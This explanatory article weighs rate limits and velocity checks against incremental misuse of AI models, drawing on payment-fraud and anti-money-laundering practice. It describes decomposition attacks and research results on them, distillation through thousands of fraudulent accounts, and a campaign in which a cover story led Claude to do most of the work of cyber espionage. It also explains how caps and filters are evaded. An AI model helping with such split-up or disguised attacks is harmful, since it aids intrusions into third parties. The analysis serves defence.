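# Rate limits and velocity checks as defenses against incremental misuse of AI models

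## What are rate limits, velocity checks and incremental misuse?

Rate limits and velocity checks are controls on how fast, and in what pattern, someone may use a service. A rate limit caps how many requests or other units one user may consume in a given time. Online services use rate limits to keep servers running and share capacity among users. A velocity check counts events that share an identifier, such as a card, an account or a device, and acts when the count over some period passes a threshold. Banks and payment companies use velocity checks to catch fraud. Companies that sell access to AI models might use both against incremental misuse, which builds up over many requests, none of which looks harmful alone.

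Suppose a user asks a model for a short function that lists the files in a folder. Programmers often ask for this because backup tools and photo albums need it. A harmful program may need it too, along with a few other equally ordinary functions. Many AI services rely on a stateless filter, a safeguard that judges each request with no memory of earlier ones. The attacker's request can be word for word the same as an honest programmer's request for the same piece of help (a matched benign request), so the filter has to treat them alike. It must either give the attacker a piece of the harmful program or refuse the honest programmer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a better stateless filter would not help, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two users.

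### Decomposition and distillation

The file-listing case is a small part of a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a task the model would refuse into requests it will answer, then combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes three steps. The attacker splits a task X into sub-tasks X₁ to Xₙ, sends each one to the target model T to get an answer Yᵢ = T(Xᵢ), and combines the answers in a step C to get the result Y = C({Y₁, …, Yₙ}). A weaker model can do both the splitting and the combining. Because each sub-task is benign in itself, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, which is wording that tricks a model into giving an answer it would normally withhold.

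*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes an earlier variant in which the harmless tasks only resemble the harmful one. The weak model invents these tasks, a frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. In a test on malicious Python scripts, every weak model did better with this help than without it, and better than the frontier models did on their own.

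Not every harmful task suits incremental misuse. Sun and colleagues include a task in their test set only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot finish it unaided, and that model can split it into two or more requests that the service would answer if each were sent alone. Their 91 tasks split into 365 pieces, about four per task.

In adversarial distillation, someone collects a model's outputs in bulk, without permission, to train a competing model. No single answer matters much, and the collection may run to millions of requests, which makes it a very different target for a limit on pace than misuse that takes four requests. The collector can also split the work among many accounts, a case that *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) analyses.

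### How a rate limit works

The simplest method is the fixed window. The service counts each user's requests, rejects any over the limit, and resets the count to zero when the window ends. *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core* (Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson), a guide to Microsoft's web framework, gives the example of four requests per 12 seconds. Users can exceed this rate around the boundary between windows. A user who sends four requests in the last second of one window and four in the first second of the next gets eight through in about two seconds.

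A sliding window removes that gap by counting requests over the most recent stretch of time. The exact version stores the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory and processing on a busy service, so engineers use approximations, such as dividing the window into segments. Kahbazi and colleagues give the example of a limit of 100 requests in 30 seconds, with three ten-second segments. A user who sends 20 requests in the first segment, 30 in the second and 40 in the third has 10 left. At second 30, the oldest segment drops out of the window, its 20 requests become available again, and the user can send 30.

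Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes another shortcut, used by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. The service stores only two counts, one for the current minute and one for the minute before. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and 42 arrived in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and one more request would exceed the limit. The method assumes that the 42 requests arrived evenly, which they may not have, but in a check on 400 million requests it gave the wrong decision for only 0.003% of them.

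The token bucket works differently. Each user has a bucket that holds a fixed number of permits, called tokens. Every request uses one up, and new ones arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Take a bucket that holds 10 and gains one a second. A user who has been idle sends 15 requests at once: ten pass, five fail, and the bucket is empty. From then on one request a second gets through, however many the user sends. If the user stops for ten seconds, the bucket refills and another burst of ten can pass. Over any stretch of T seconds, a bucket of capacity B with refill rate r lets through at most

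B + rT

requests, which in this case comes to 10 + 3,600 in an hour. The size of the burst matters over a few seconds. Over hours, nearly everything depends on the refill rate.

A concurrency limit caps how many requests a user can have in progress at once. It does not limit the total number of requests, because the user can start a new one whenever another finishes.

### What AI providers count

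AI companies apply these methods to several quantities at once, and a user who exhausts any one of them has to wait. The word "token" has a second meaning here: a chunk of text, roughly a word or part of one, which is the unit in which models read and write and in which companies usually bill. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket with separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI counts requests and tokens by the minute and by the day, and for some models images or minutes of audio. Google's *Rate limits* combines a daily quota that resets at midnight Pacific time, which is a fixed window, with a spending limit over a rolling ten minutes, which is a sliding one. In late 2026 the published terms included these:

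| Company | Pace | Spending | Bulk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For Claude Opus 5.5, from 4,000 to 13,000 requests and from 2 to 10 million input tokens a minute, depending on tier | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on tier | From 200,000 to 500,000 requests waiting in the batch queue |
| OpenAI | Varies by model and tier | A monthly usage limit for each organisation | A cap on input tokens in the queue for each model |
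| Google | Varies by model and tier | $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes, depending on tier | 100 batch requests at the same time |

Some limits cap how fast usage can grow as well as how high it can get. Anthropic restricts how far an organisation's usage of a model can rise above its recent peak each minute, and OpenAI advises customers to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes once they pass a million input tokens a minute.

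All three companies list abuse among their reasons for having limits, but the limits seem to have been shaped by capacity and billing. OpenAI's example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, and its other reasons are fair access and server load. Anthropic cites misuse, capacity, accidental overspending and fair sharing of resources. For most models, it doesn't count input that its servers already hold in a cache, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute who draws 80% of the input from the cache can process 10 million. This exemption makes sense for managing server load but little sense for preventing misuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, likewise finds that rate limits are used for billing, abuse prevention and capacity allocation.

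The limits also rise as a customer spends more. Google moves a customer up to its second paid tier after $100 in payments and three days, and to the third after $1,000 and 30 days. Such waiting periods slow down someone who opens a new account to abuse it. Anthropic says new organisations may start below its standard limits as part of its work against fraud and abuse.

The caps apply to customers, and a customer is often a company with many users. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects rather than individual users, and advises developers who build products on its models to cap each of their own users to guard against automated, high-volume misuse. These quotas don't depend on what a request is about, and they are all far too high to stop a task that takes four requests.

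### The five parts of a velocity rule

A velocity rule needs an identifier, an event, a window, a threshold and an action. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* explains how to set up such rules in Braintree, its payment gateway, which links a shop's checkout to the card networks. Merchants must fill in exactly these five fields, under slightly different names. The basic example rejects card verifications once seven or more with the same customer email address arrive within 15 minutes. The email address is the identifier and a verification is the event. An honest customer has little reason to add seven cards in that time. The rule is aimed at carding, in which a thief runs a batch of stolen card numbers through a checkout to learn which ones still work.

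A merchant can also have the gateway count how many different card numbers are used under one customer ID, which distinguishes someone testing cards from someone who buys often with the same card. The payments company Adyen also lets its clients track the total amount paid. One rule in Adyen's *Examples of transaction rules* declines payments once the total for the last 12 hours passes €2,000, and other rules use counters that reset at a set time each day, week or month.

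A velocity rule can trigger actions other than refusal. PayPal recommends that merchants begin with an email alert and switch to automatic rejection only when the rule has proved reliable. A rule can also add points to a risk score that combines several signals. Adyen's *How do I manage Velocity rules?* advises against giving velocity rules a very high score, because that risks blocking genuine shoppers.

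Velocity checks work much like rate limits. Cloudflare's customers, for example, can use its rate limiter to count failed logins from one internet address, which is effectively a velocity check. The two differ in what exceeding the threshold implies. A rate limit applies the same cap to everyone on a tier, and exceeding it implies nothing about intent. Anthropic's error message usually includes the number of seconds to wait before the same request can be sent again. A velocity rule flags a pattern that honest customers seldom produce, and the Braintree gateway records fraud as the reason when it rejects a payment under such a rule.

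An AI company could write such a rule, for instance by counting how often the model refuses one account's requests in a day. But a velocity check has to count something that honest users rarely repeat, and a decomposition attack may not involve anything like that. An honest user could easily request four ordinary functions in an afternoon.

A stateful monitor is meant to close that gap by analyzing the content of a request together with that of earlier requests, whereas a velocity check only keeps a count. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates direct harm, where a single message carries out a harmful intent, from messages that are harmful only in the context of others. A stateless filter can in principle catch direct harm, but catching the second kind takes both memory and judgement, since nobody can give the monitor a complete list of harmful aims in advance.

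The monitor must also group requests that belong together. Linked accounts are accounts that the service can identify as belonging to one actor, which lets the monitor add up what that actor has received. Sun and colleagues describe the two ways this can fail. The service can split one attacker's requests among several histories, so that the attack may pass, or it can merge the requests of unrelated people, whose innocent questions may together look like a plot.

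### Blocking now or reporting later

Finance uses velocity rules to detect fraud and to monitor for money laundering. Visa describes fraud detection as identifying and blocking particular transactions in real time. Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring checks the whole flow of payments for signs of crime, including structuring, the splitting of a sum into smaller transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. When it finds something, it usually raises an alert, and a compliance team investigates and, if necessary, reports to the authorities. By then the payment has often gone through, although the monitoring systems that Visa describes can also block a payment immediately.

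AI services have the same choice. A safeguard that decides whether to block the model's answer before it goes out works like fraud control. A team that reviews logs and closes accounts works more like AML monitoring. It can end a campaign that needs months of further requests, but it cannot take back answers the attacker already has. If the task was split into only four pieces, the attacker may already have all the answers.

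Either way, the rule will sometimes flag or block legitimate activity. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate users, requests or transactions affected. Sun and colleagues count a defence as usable only if it blocks at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad before any rule applies. When the base rate is very low, even a rule with a small false positive rate can flag mostly innocent people.

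## How much time and money does a limit on pace cost an attacker?

The cost depends mainly on how many requests the attacker needs. Suppose a task takes n requests, the service allows each account r requests a day, and the attacker has k accounts. If an account costs P and a request costs c, the task takes

n / (rk) days

and costs

kP + nc.

Under a cap of 100 requests a day, an attacker who wants 13 million exchanges with a model to train a competing one needs 130,000 days, or about 356 years, with one account. With 20,000 accounts, it takes 6.5 days. An attacker who needs only four requests can make them all immediately with a single account.

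An attacker could plausibly obtain 20,000 accounts. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

To send n requests in D days under a cap of r requests per account per day, an attacker needs n/(rD) accounts. If each account costs P, the cap adds P/(rD) to the price of each request. Suppose an account costs $3, a request costs one cent, and the cap is 100 requests a day. The 13 million requests cost $130,000. Finishing in 30 days takes about 4,333 accounts, which add $13,000, or 10%. A cap of 10 requests a day would raise the cost of accounts to $130,000, as much as the requests. These prices are invented, but at any prices a cap ten times tighter requires ten times as many accounts, which makes the collection more expensive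 but not impossible.

Real caps on pace are much looser than 100 requests a day. Anthropic's lowest cap for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, which would let one account make 13 million requests in under two and a half days, but the monthly spending limit would probably stop it first. At a cent a request, an account limited to $500 a month would need almost 22 years, although a top-tier account, limited to $200,000 a month, could make all the requests within a month. A spending limit can therefore slow distillation far more than a limit on pace.

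### How many requests each kind of misuse needs

Distillation needs the most requests. Automated cyber operations, in which an AI agent carries out the steps of a break-in, seem to need thousands. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports thousands of requests at the peak but gives no total.

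An attacker can also keep rewording a refused request until the model answers it. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average. With one account limited to 100 requests a day, that takes about ten days if p is one in 1,000, but only a few minutes if p is one in ten. A limit on pace therefore delays attackers most when the model is already hard to jailbreak. Researchers who test jailbreaks tend to assume few tries. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), for example, allowed twelve calls per task.

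Decomposed tasks need the fewest requests, between one and twelve in the experiments below. The table shows how long each kind of misuse takes at 100 requests per account per day. For a cyber operation, it uses an example figure of 5,000 requests.

| Kind of misuse | Requests | With one account | With 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distillation | 13 million | 356 years | 3.6 years |
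| Automated cyber operation | 5,000 | 50 days | Half a day |
| Repeated attempts at a refused request | 12 to 1,000 | At once, or up to 10 days | At once |
| Decomposed task | 1 to 12 | At once | At once |

A service would have to limit each account to one request a week to stretch a four-request task over four weeks. Hardly anyone would use such a service, and an attacker with four accounts would still finish the task in a day.

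### The experiments behind decomposition

In 2023 Glukhov and others argued that no censoring of a model's answers could make it safe against decomposition. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea. The researchers chose dangerous questions about biology and chemistry that a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. They gave each question to a small open model and let it consult a larger model, running the same filter on everything that went into and came out of the larger one. In each round the small model wrote some innocent-looking sub-questions, kept whatever was useful in the answers, and used these notes to write the next batch. It then answered the original question from its notes.

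Because the questions were multiple-choice, the researchers could measure how much the small model had learned. If it gave the correct answer a probability of q before the attack and p afterwards, the leak was

p × log(p/q).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% counts as 1.15. The formula multiplies the logarithm by p because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is much less worrying than one from 10% to 90%, though both are ninefold.

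With Mistral 7B as the small model, the average leak from decomposition on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak method that also uses a model to write its prompts. The chemistry figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Llama 8B, decomposition did significantly better than PAIR in both subjects. It also set off the filter less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, compared with up to twice for PAIR. Both methods ran under a limit on the number of interactions. The limit made little difference to decomposition, which typically needed about six.

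Glukhov and colleagues also calculated what a limit on the number of questions could guarantee. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for what the answers reveal jointly, which is zero if they don't depend on one another. A lower cap therefore adds some safety, but only if the service also limits how much each answer leaks. Their proposed defence returns the real answer with probability ε divided by the most that any answer could leak, and otherwise returns nothing useful. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the provider will tolerate 0.5 in total. If the attacker can ask five questions, ε is 0.1 and the service answers one question in ten, which falls to one in 200 if the attacker can ask 100. Honest users who ask the same questions get the same treatment, and the attacker can start a new count by opening another account.

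Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiments in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* needed even fewer requests. In one, a person divided the work in advance so that a frontier model wrote a secure program and a weaker model then edited it to add a security hole. This took one harmless request to the frontier model. On 300 such tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded much more than 3% of the time alone. In another experiment, the weaker model invented related harmless tasks, and the attack took three requests. On hacking scripts, this method succeeded up to 22% of the time, against 11% for the best single model. GPT-4 judged the results in both experiments, which is a weakness, though the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain.

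Later researchers mostly changed the tasks. Brown and colleagues objected that two Claude models answered over 99.9% of the questions in the collection Glukhov's team had drawn on, so an attacker could often just ask directly. They generated 4,800 new candidate questions and kept 50, all in biology, that safe models refused, weak models got wrong, and capable models without strong safeguards could answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly. The best jailbreak method raised this to 19%, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, and decomposition raised it to between 45% and 51%. Decomposition's advantage was largest on models that refuse a lot. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a simple jailbreak did slightly better than decomposition.

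Research on decomposition has also extended from questions to agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 tasks for agents that use tools, each designed to split into harmless-looking steps. Harder tasks may need more steps, but none of this work suggests that they would need nearly enough to reach a daily cap.

### Speed as a warning sign

Speed might reveal an attacker even if the cap is too high to stop the attack, and the GTG-1002 campaign is a good test of this. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Their software split each operation into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own and passed them to copies of Claude. The attackers had told Claude it was working on defensive security tests, and it did 80 to 90% of the work.

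Anthropic first announced that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still too fast for human hackers, but five requests a second is only 300 a minute, less than a tenth of the lowest cap for Claude Opus 5.5 a year later, so a limit at that level would not have slowed the campaign. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that duration mattered at least as much as speed.

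A velocity rule could use a lower threshold and flag any account that works faster than a person can, but this would also flag legitimate coding agents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in which AI agents spent a week building a web browser without human intervention. They made 10 million tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command, an average of more than 16 a second. One model response can contain several tool calls, so the number of requests may have been lower, but the pace was at least comparable to GTG-1002's. Cursor's engineer told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

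This project was unusual. Fortune (2026) reported Cursor's claim that it was one of the first times AI had sustained complex, open-ended software work for a week without human guidance. One demonstration by a large customer proves that work at this pace can be innocent, but not that ordinary developers work this fast. Cursor's planning agents also gave narrow jobs to worker agents that had no information about the larger system, much as GTG-1002's software did.

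Regular timing also shows only that software is sending the requests, which is normal on a developer's account. Lee lists variation in the gaps between requests as a useful signal, low for bots and high for humans, and built it into a simulated set of user sessions. Speed and timing are better evidence on a consumer chat account, where the provider expects a person to be typing.

### The case for limits that classify nothing

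One advantage of a plain cap over a monitor is that it doesn't try to tell good requests from bad ones, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. GTG-1002 got past Claude's training with a cover story, and decomposition gets past filters, but neither trick would get an attacker any extra requests under a cap. Lee adds that a rate limit works the same way whatever model is behind it, so a provider doesn't have to rebuild it for each release. For attacks that exhaust a service's computing power, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, similarly recommend limiting the amount of work the system will accept instead of trying to recognise every attack.

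The cap has to count the right thing, though. Gu and colleagues point out that one ordinary-looking request can set off an enormous amount of computation and still pass a limit on the number of requests. *Chatter Attack* (2026) reports a test of this in a simulated AI service, where the measure of resource use was 2.2 in normal conditions and 17.4 under attack. A rate limit on each user lowered it only to 16.4, while a cap on the length of answers lowered it to 6.2. Blocking the attacker's internet address lowered it to 7.4, but it rose to 19.3 when the attacker began rotating addresses. That attack was meant to waste computing power rather than to extract anything, but a limit on requests has the same gap if an attacker can fit two sub-tasks into one message.

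The bigger objection is that a cap burdens heavy honest users. If each of Cursor's tool calls had needed its own request, a cap of 100 a day would have stretched the week's work to about 274 years. Jones and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when they tested whether models could write manipulative tweets. Their prompts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, so they quickly hit the rate limits. Testing a single frontier model took days, so they cut the experiment short. An attacker targeting one victim would have needed only three requests to that model, so the limits would have slowed the attack much less than they slowed the research.

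An attacker can also respond to a cap in ways that an honest company can't, such as registering thousands of accounts under false names. Providers reduce the burden on honest customers by giving established ones higher limits, but this makes those customers' accounts worth stealing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the credential that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with such a key gets the owner's limits and can hide malicious requests among the owner's.

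### Why throttling works against password guessing

Password systems are the best-known success for limits on pace. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, say a service must disable a password or other means of logging in after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of success. The guidelines also suggest making users wait after each failure, from 30 seconds at first up to an hour as they approach the limit.

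This works because guessing a password takes many tries, and nearly all of them fail. Honest people rarely get a password wrong 100 times in a row, so the service can count failures without troubling many of them. It counts them on the account under attack, so the total keeps rising however many computers or identities the attacker uses. An AI service keeps its count on the attacker's own account, so opening a new account resets it. A decomposition attack may also involve no failures. To copy the password system, an AI company would have to recognise a particular harmful goal and then count progress towards it across all its users.

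Even password throttling has weaknesses. An attacker can deliberately lock someone out by entering wrong passwords, which is why NIST suggests measures like checking for bots before a login attempt. Throttling also only limits guesses made through the service. Someone who steals a database of scrambled passwords can test many billions of guesses a second on their own computers. Decomposition is also partly offline, since the attacker's own model splits the task and combines the answers where no provider can limit it.

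### When delay is worth having

Delay is useful if something can happen in the meantime, such as an investigation. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of GTG-1002's campaign and banned accounts as it found them. If the cap is r requests a day and an account survives for L days before the provider closes it, the attacker gets at most rL requests from it. An attacker who needs n requests therefore needs n/(rL) accounts in total, however many run at once. At 100 requests a day and ten days per account, collecting 13 million exchanges takes 13,000 accounts. If the provider closes each account after one day, the attacker needs 130,000. Halving the cap doubles the number of accounts needed, and so does finding them twice as fast, so caps and investigations strengthen each other. A 5,000-request cyber operation would need five accounts at the slower rate of detection and 50 at the faster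 one, while a four-request task would need one account at either rate.

Cyber operations leave investigators little time. In Anthropic's example of GTG-1002 finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The company's 2026 report describes attackers who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If such a break-in takes 1,000 requests, a cap of 100 a day would stretch it to ten days, and the victim might well notice and cancel the token. Programmers wouldn't accept that cap on their normal accounts. A provider could perhaps impose it on new accounts for their first few weeks, but that wouldn't stop someone with a stolen key to an older account.

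Delay also hurts attackers when what they want loses value over time. A company that copies a model wants the current one, and Lee notes that one of the three Chinese companies switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If a cap made the collection take two years, most of the answers would come from an outdated model. Instructions for making a weapon don't go out of date in this way, so an attacker who has to wait a month for them can still do the same damage, unless the attacker is caught first.

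## How do banks and card networks set and tune velocity rules?

Every velocity rule needs a threshold that honest customers seldom reach and criminals can't easily stay under. Payment companies look for this threshold by studying customer behavior and testing what different thresholds would catch. Card testing is the simplest case, because the crime takes many attempts.

### Card testing

In card testing, also called carding, thieves check stolen card numbers at a shop's checkout. Some also guess, varying the number, expiry date or security code until a combination passes, which Visa calls enumeration. Most attempts fail, so a rule that counted only completed payments would miss most of them.

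The Braintree rule described earlier rejects the seventh card, so a thief could still test six cards every 15 minutes, or 576 a day, and use a second email address to test more. If the merchant rejected the third verification instead, the thief could test only 192 cards a day per address, but a shopper who mistyped the card details twice would also be rejected on the third try.

Card networks set much coarser thresholds, which apply to a merchant's whole business. Under Visa's rules (2025), a merchant exceeds the threshold if, in a month, it has at least 300,000 enumerated attempts and these make up at least 20% of its authorisation requests (requests to a bank to approve a payment). Both counts include declined attempts. According to the payments company Solidgate, Visa identifies enumerated attempts with its own scoring system.

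A merchant crosses Visa's threshold only when it meets both conditions. The minimum count keeps small shops under the threshold during a brief attack, while the ratio does the same for large shops where enumerated requests are a small part of the traffic. Enumerated requests reach 20% of the total when there are a quarter as many of them as honest ones. A shop with 100,000 honest requests a month meets the ratio at 25,000 enumerated requests, but stays under the threshold until there are 300,000, or 75% of its traffic. A shop with 10 million honest requests meets the minimum count at 300,000, but stays under the threshold until there are 2.5 million.

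A thief could test thousands of cards a day at one shop without pushing it over this threshold. Visa is trying to make merchants and the acquirers that process their payments install finer rules of their own. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 per dispute or fraud report for merchants over the enumeration threshold.

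Visa also calculates the ratio of fraud reports and disputes to settled payments, counting only payments made without the card present. On 1 April 2026 it lowered the merchant threshold for this ratio from 2.2% to 1.5% in Asia-Pacific, Canada, the EU and the US, with a minimum of 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A merchant with 1,500 cases and 100,000 settled payments in a month would reach the threshold and owe $12,000, at $8 a case.

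### Limits on a running total

European payment law uses a different kind of threshold, which limits how much a customer can spend between identity checks. Payment providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of different kinds, chosen from something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something the customer holds (such as a card) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, lets providers skip this check for small contactless payments until their running total or count passes a limit. The chapter also sets lower limits for remote payments, such as online purchases, and the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has a sterling version of these limits.

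| Payments without a fresh check | Each payment | Running total | Payments in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| EU, remote | €30 | €100 | 5 |
| UK, contactless, until 19 March 2026 | £100 | £300 | 5 |
| UK, remote | £25 | £85 | 5 |

The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, has clarified that a provider applies either the running total or the count, not both. Under the count, a thief with a stolen card could make five payments of €50, or €250 in all. Under the total, the thief would have to stop sooner, but an honest customer could buy dozens of coffees before entering a PIN.

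Unlike ordinary rate limits, these limits don't reset after a set time. The count returns to zero only when the customer passes a new check, so a thief gains nothing by waiting.

As the EBA explains, the contactless limits apply to each payment instrument, and one account can have several, such as a second card for a spouse. Someone who steals both cards therefore gets two allowances. Counting by account would prevent this, but one spouse's shopping could then trigger a PIN request for the other.

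The UK has dropped fixed contactless limits. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) argued for the change on the grounds that prices had risen since the regulator last set the limits in 2021 and that fraud detection was improving. Contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, about 6% of all unauthorised payment fraud. Since 19 March 2026, the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) has let providers skip strong customer authentication on any contactless payment they identify as low risk, though they must still monitor transactions for fraud.

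Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, objected to this, arguing that limits can be useful friction for people in vulnerable circumstances, such as those with poor mental health who may be more at risk of debt or scams. It noted that 56% of the industry respondents to the FCA's earlier paper wanted no change, and that 78% of the consumers who responded wanted to keep the £100 limit. Payment Expert's *Not even the sky is the (contactless) limit* (2025) reported the regulator's worst-case estimate that limits of £150 per payment and £450 in total could increase fraud by up to £31.3 million a year. Little has changed so far. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, still lists a £100 limit and a PIN request after at most £300, and has told customers that most will not see immediate changes.

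The new rule relies on providers noticing when they have misjudged risk. They have a reason to, since they must usually refund customers for unauthorised payments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that, under the FCA's guidance, a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a provider is using the exemption for payments it doesn't cover. An older exemption for online payments treats rising fraud more strictly, requiring a provider whose fraud rate exceeds a reference rate to notify the regulator and stop using the exemption until the rate falls.

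The EU's fixed limits remain in force, though a new Payment Services Regulation may lead to changes. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament still has to vote. Zammit and Savona, writing for a law firm, say the text clarifies the exemptions for low-value payments and calls for the EBA to update its authentication standards. PwC Legal expects most of the EBA's new standards 12 to 18 months after the regulation takes effect.

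### Setting a first threshold

In anti-money-laundering work, banks mostly choose their own thresholds. They first divide customers into segments that they expect to behave alike. Depositing €15,000 in cash in a month is probably normal for a café, but a student who does the same needs to explain it. A single threshold for both would either flag nearly every café or miss nearly every student whose deposits are suspicious.

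Oracle's *Recommending Thresholds*, part of the manual for its monitoring software, describes how a bank can set a threshold. The bank adds up each customer's relevant transactions, removes extreme values and ranks the remaining totals within each customer segment. Oracle recommends treating everything below the 85th percentile as acceptable. It bases this figure on the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 84% of values are less than one standard deviation above the average.

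Sums of money rarely follow a bell curve, because a few customers usually move far more than the rest. The 85th percentile is therefore more a convention than a finding about crime. It still makes the workload predictable, because about 15% of customers will be above it whatever the shape of the distribution.

The bank then sets lower thresholds for riskier customers because it wants to examine more of them. In Oracle's simplest version, the threshold is the 85th percentile for high-risk customers, the 90th for medium-risk ones and the 95th for everyone else. With 1,000 customers at each level, the rule would flag about 150 high-risk customers, 100 medium-risk ones and 50 of the rest.

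A more elaborate version looks for jumps in the ranked totals. For amounts of money, Oracle calculates the relative increase at each tenth of a percentile. The jump at the 95th, for example, is

(p95.1 − p95.0) / p95.0,

where p95.0 is the value at that percentile and p95.1 the value one tenth of a point higher. If these are €10,000 and €10,100, the jump is 1%. If the next value up the ranking were €12,500, the jump would be 25%, and the customers above the gap might be doing something different from those below it. Oracle recommends placing the threshold just before the most prominent jump in the band for each risk level. In a small segment, say under 1,000 customers, there may not be a clear jump, and the bank can borrow the threshold of a neighbouring segment.

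All of these methods find unusual customers, who may not be criminals. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the customers in a segment even if none of them launders money. If a tenth of the segment launders money in ordinary amounts, the rule misses most of them, and their transactions help define what the bank considers normal. A bank can discover these problems only by investigating customers on both sides of the threshold.

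### Testing above and below the line

The "line" in these tests is the current threshold. In above-the-line testing, banks review cases the rule already flags to see whether a higher threshold would save work without missing crime. Below-the-line testing means checking cases just under the threshold to find crime that the rule misses. According to Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, banks run below-the-line tests by lowering the threshold by an amount taken from a statistical model and having analysts review the extra alerts to see whether any deserve a report to the authorities.

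A hypothetical bank flags customers whose cash deposits over 30 days exceed a threshold. Its customers include 10,000 cafés and 10,000 students, and it initially sets the threshold for each segment at the 95th percentile of that segment's 30-day cash deposits. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Cafés | Students |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | €20,000 | €2,000 |
| Alerts in a month | 500 | 500 |
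| Alerts that lead to a report | 20 | 15 |
| Alerts just above the line | 300 (up to €25,000) | 150 (up to €2,500) |
| Reports from those alerts | 1 | 5 |
| Customers just below the line | 700 (from €15,000) | 400 (from €1,500) |
| Suspicious cases in a sample of 100 | 0 | 3 |
| New threshold | €25,000 | €1,500 |
| Alerts after the change | 200 | 900 |

For cafés, the 300 alerts between €20,000 and €25,000 led to one report. Raising the threshold from €20,000 to €25,000 removes 60% of the work and loses one report in 20. The bank found nothing in its sample from below €20,000, so it sees no reason to lower the threshold.

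For students, the 150 alerts just above the line led to five reports, so the bank has less reason to raise the threshold. Below the line, analysts found three suspicious cases in a sample of 100 customers. If the other 300 in that band are similar, it contains about 12 such cases. The bank lowers the threshold to €1,500, which adds 400 alerts a month. Overall, it now gets 1,100 alerts instead of 1,000, but probably 11 more reports.

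The café sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If 19 of the 700 cafés just below the line were laundering money, nearly as many as the 20 cases the rule was finding, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The student estimate is rough too, because one more or one fewer suspicious case in the sample would change the projected total by four. A bank has to review far more customers to rule out rare crime below the line than to confirm that crime is common there.

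Costs complicate the decision further. In principle, a bank should keep lowering the threshold as long as

s × M > R,

where s is the share of suspicious cases in the next band down, M is the cost of missing one and R is the cost of reviewing an alert. The bank can estimate s from a sample and R from its payroll. But Deloitte argues that it cannot quantify M, because the law sets no fixed fine for each missed case, and that the choice of threshold is therefore usually subjective and informal.

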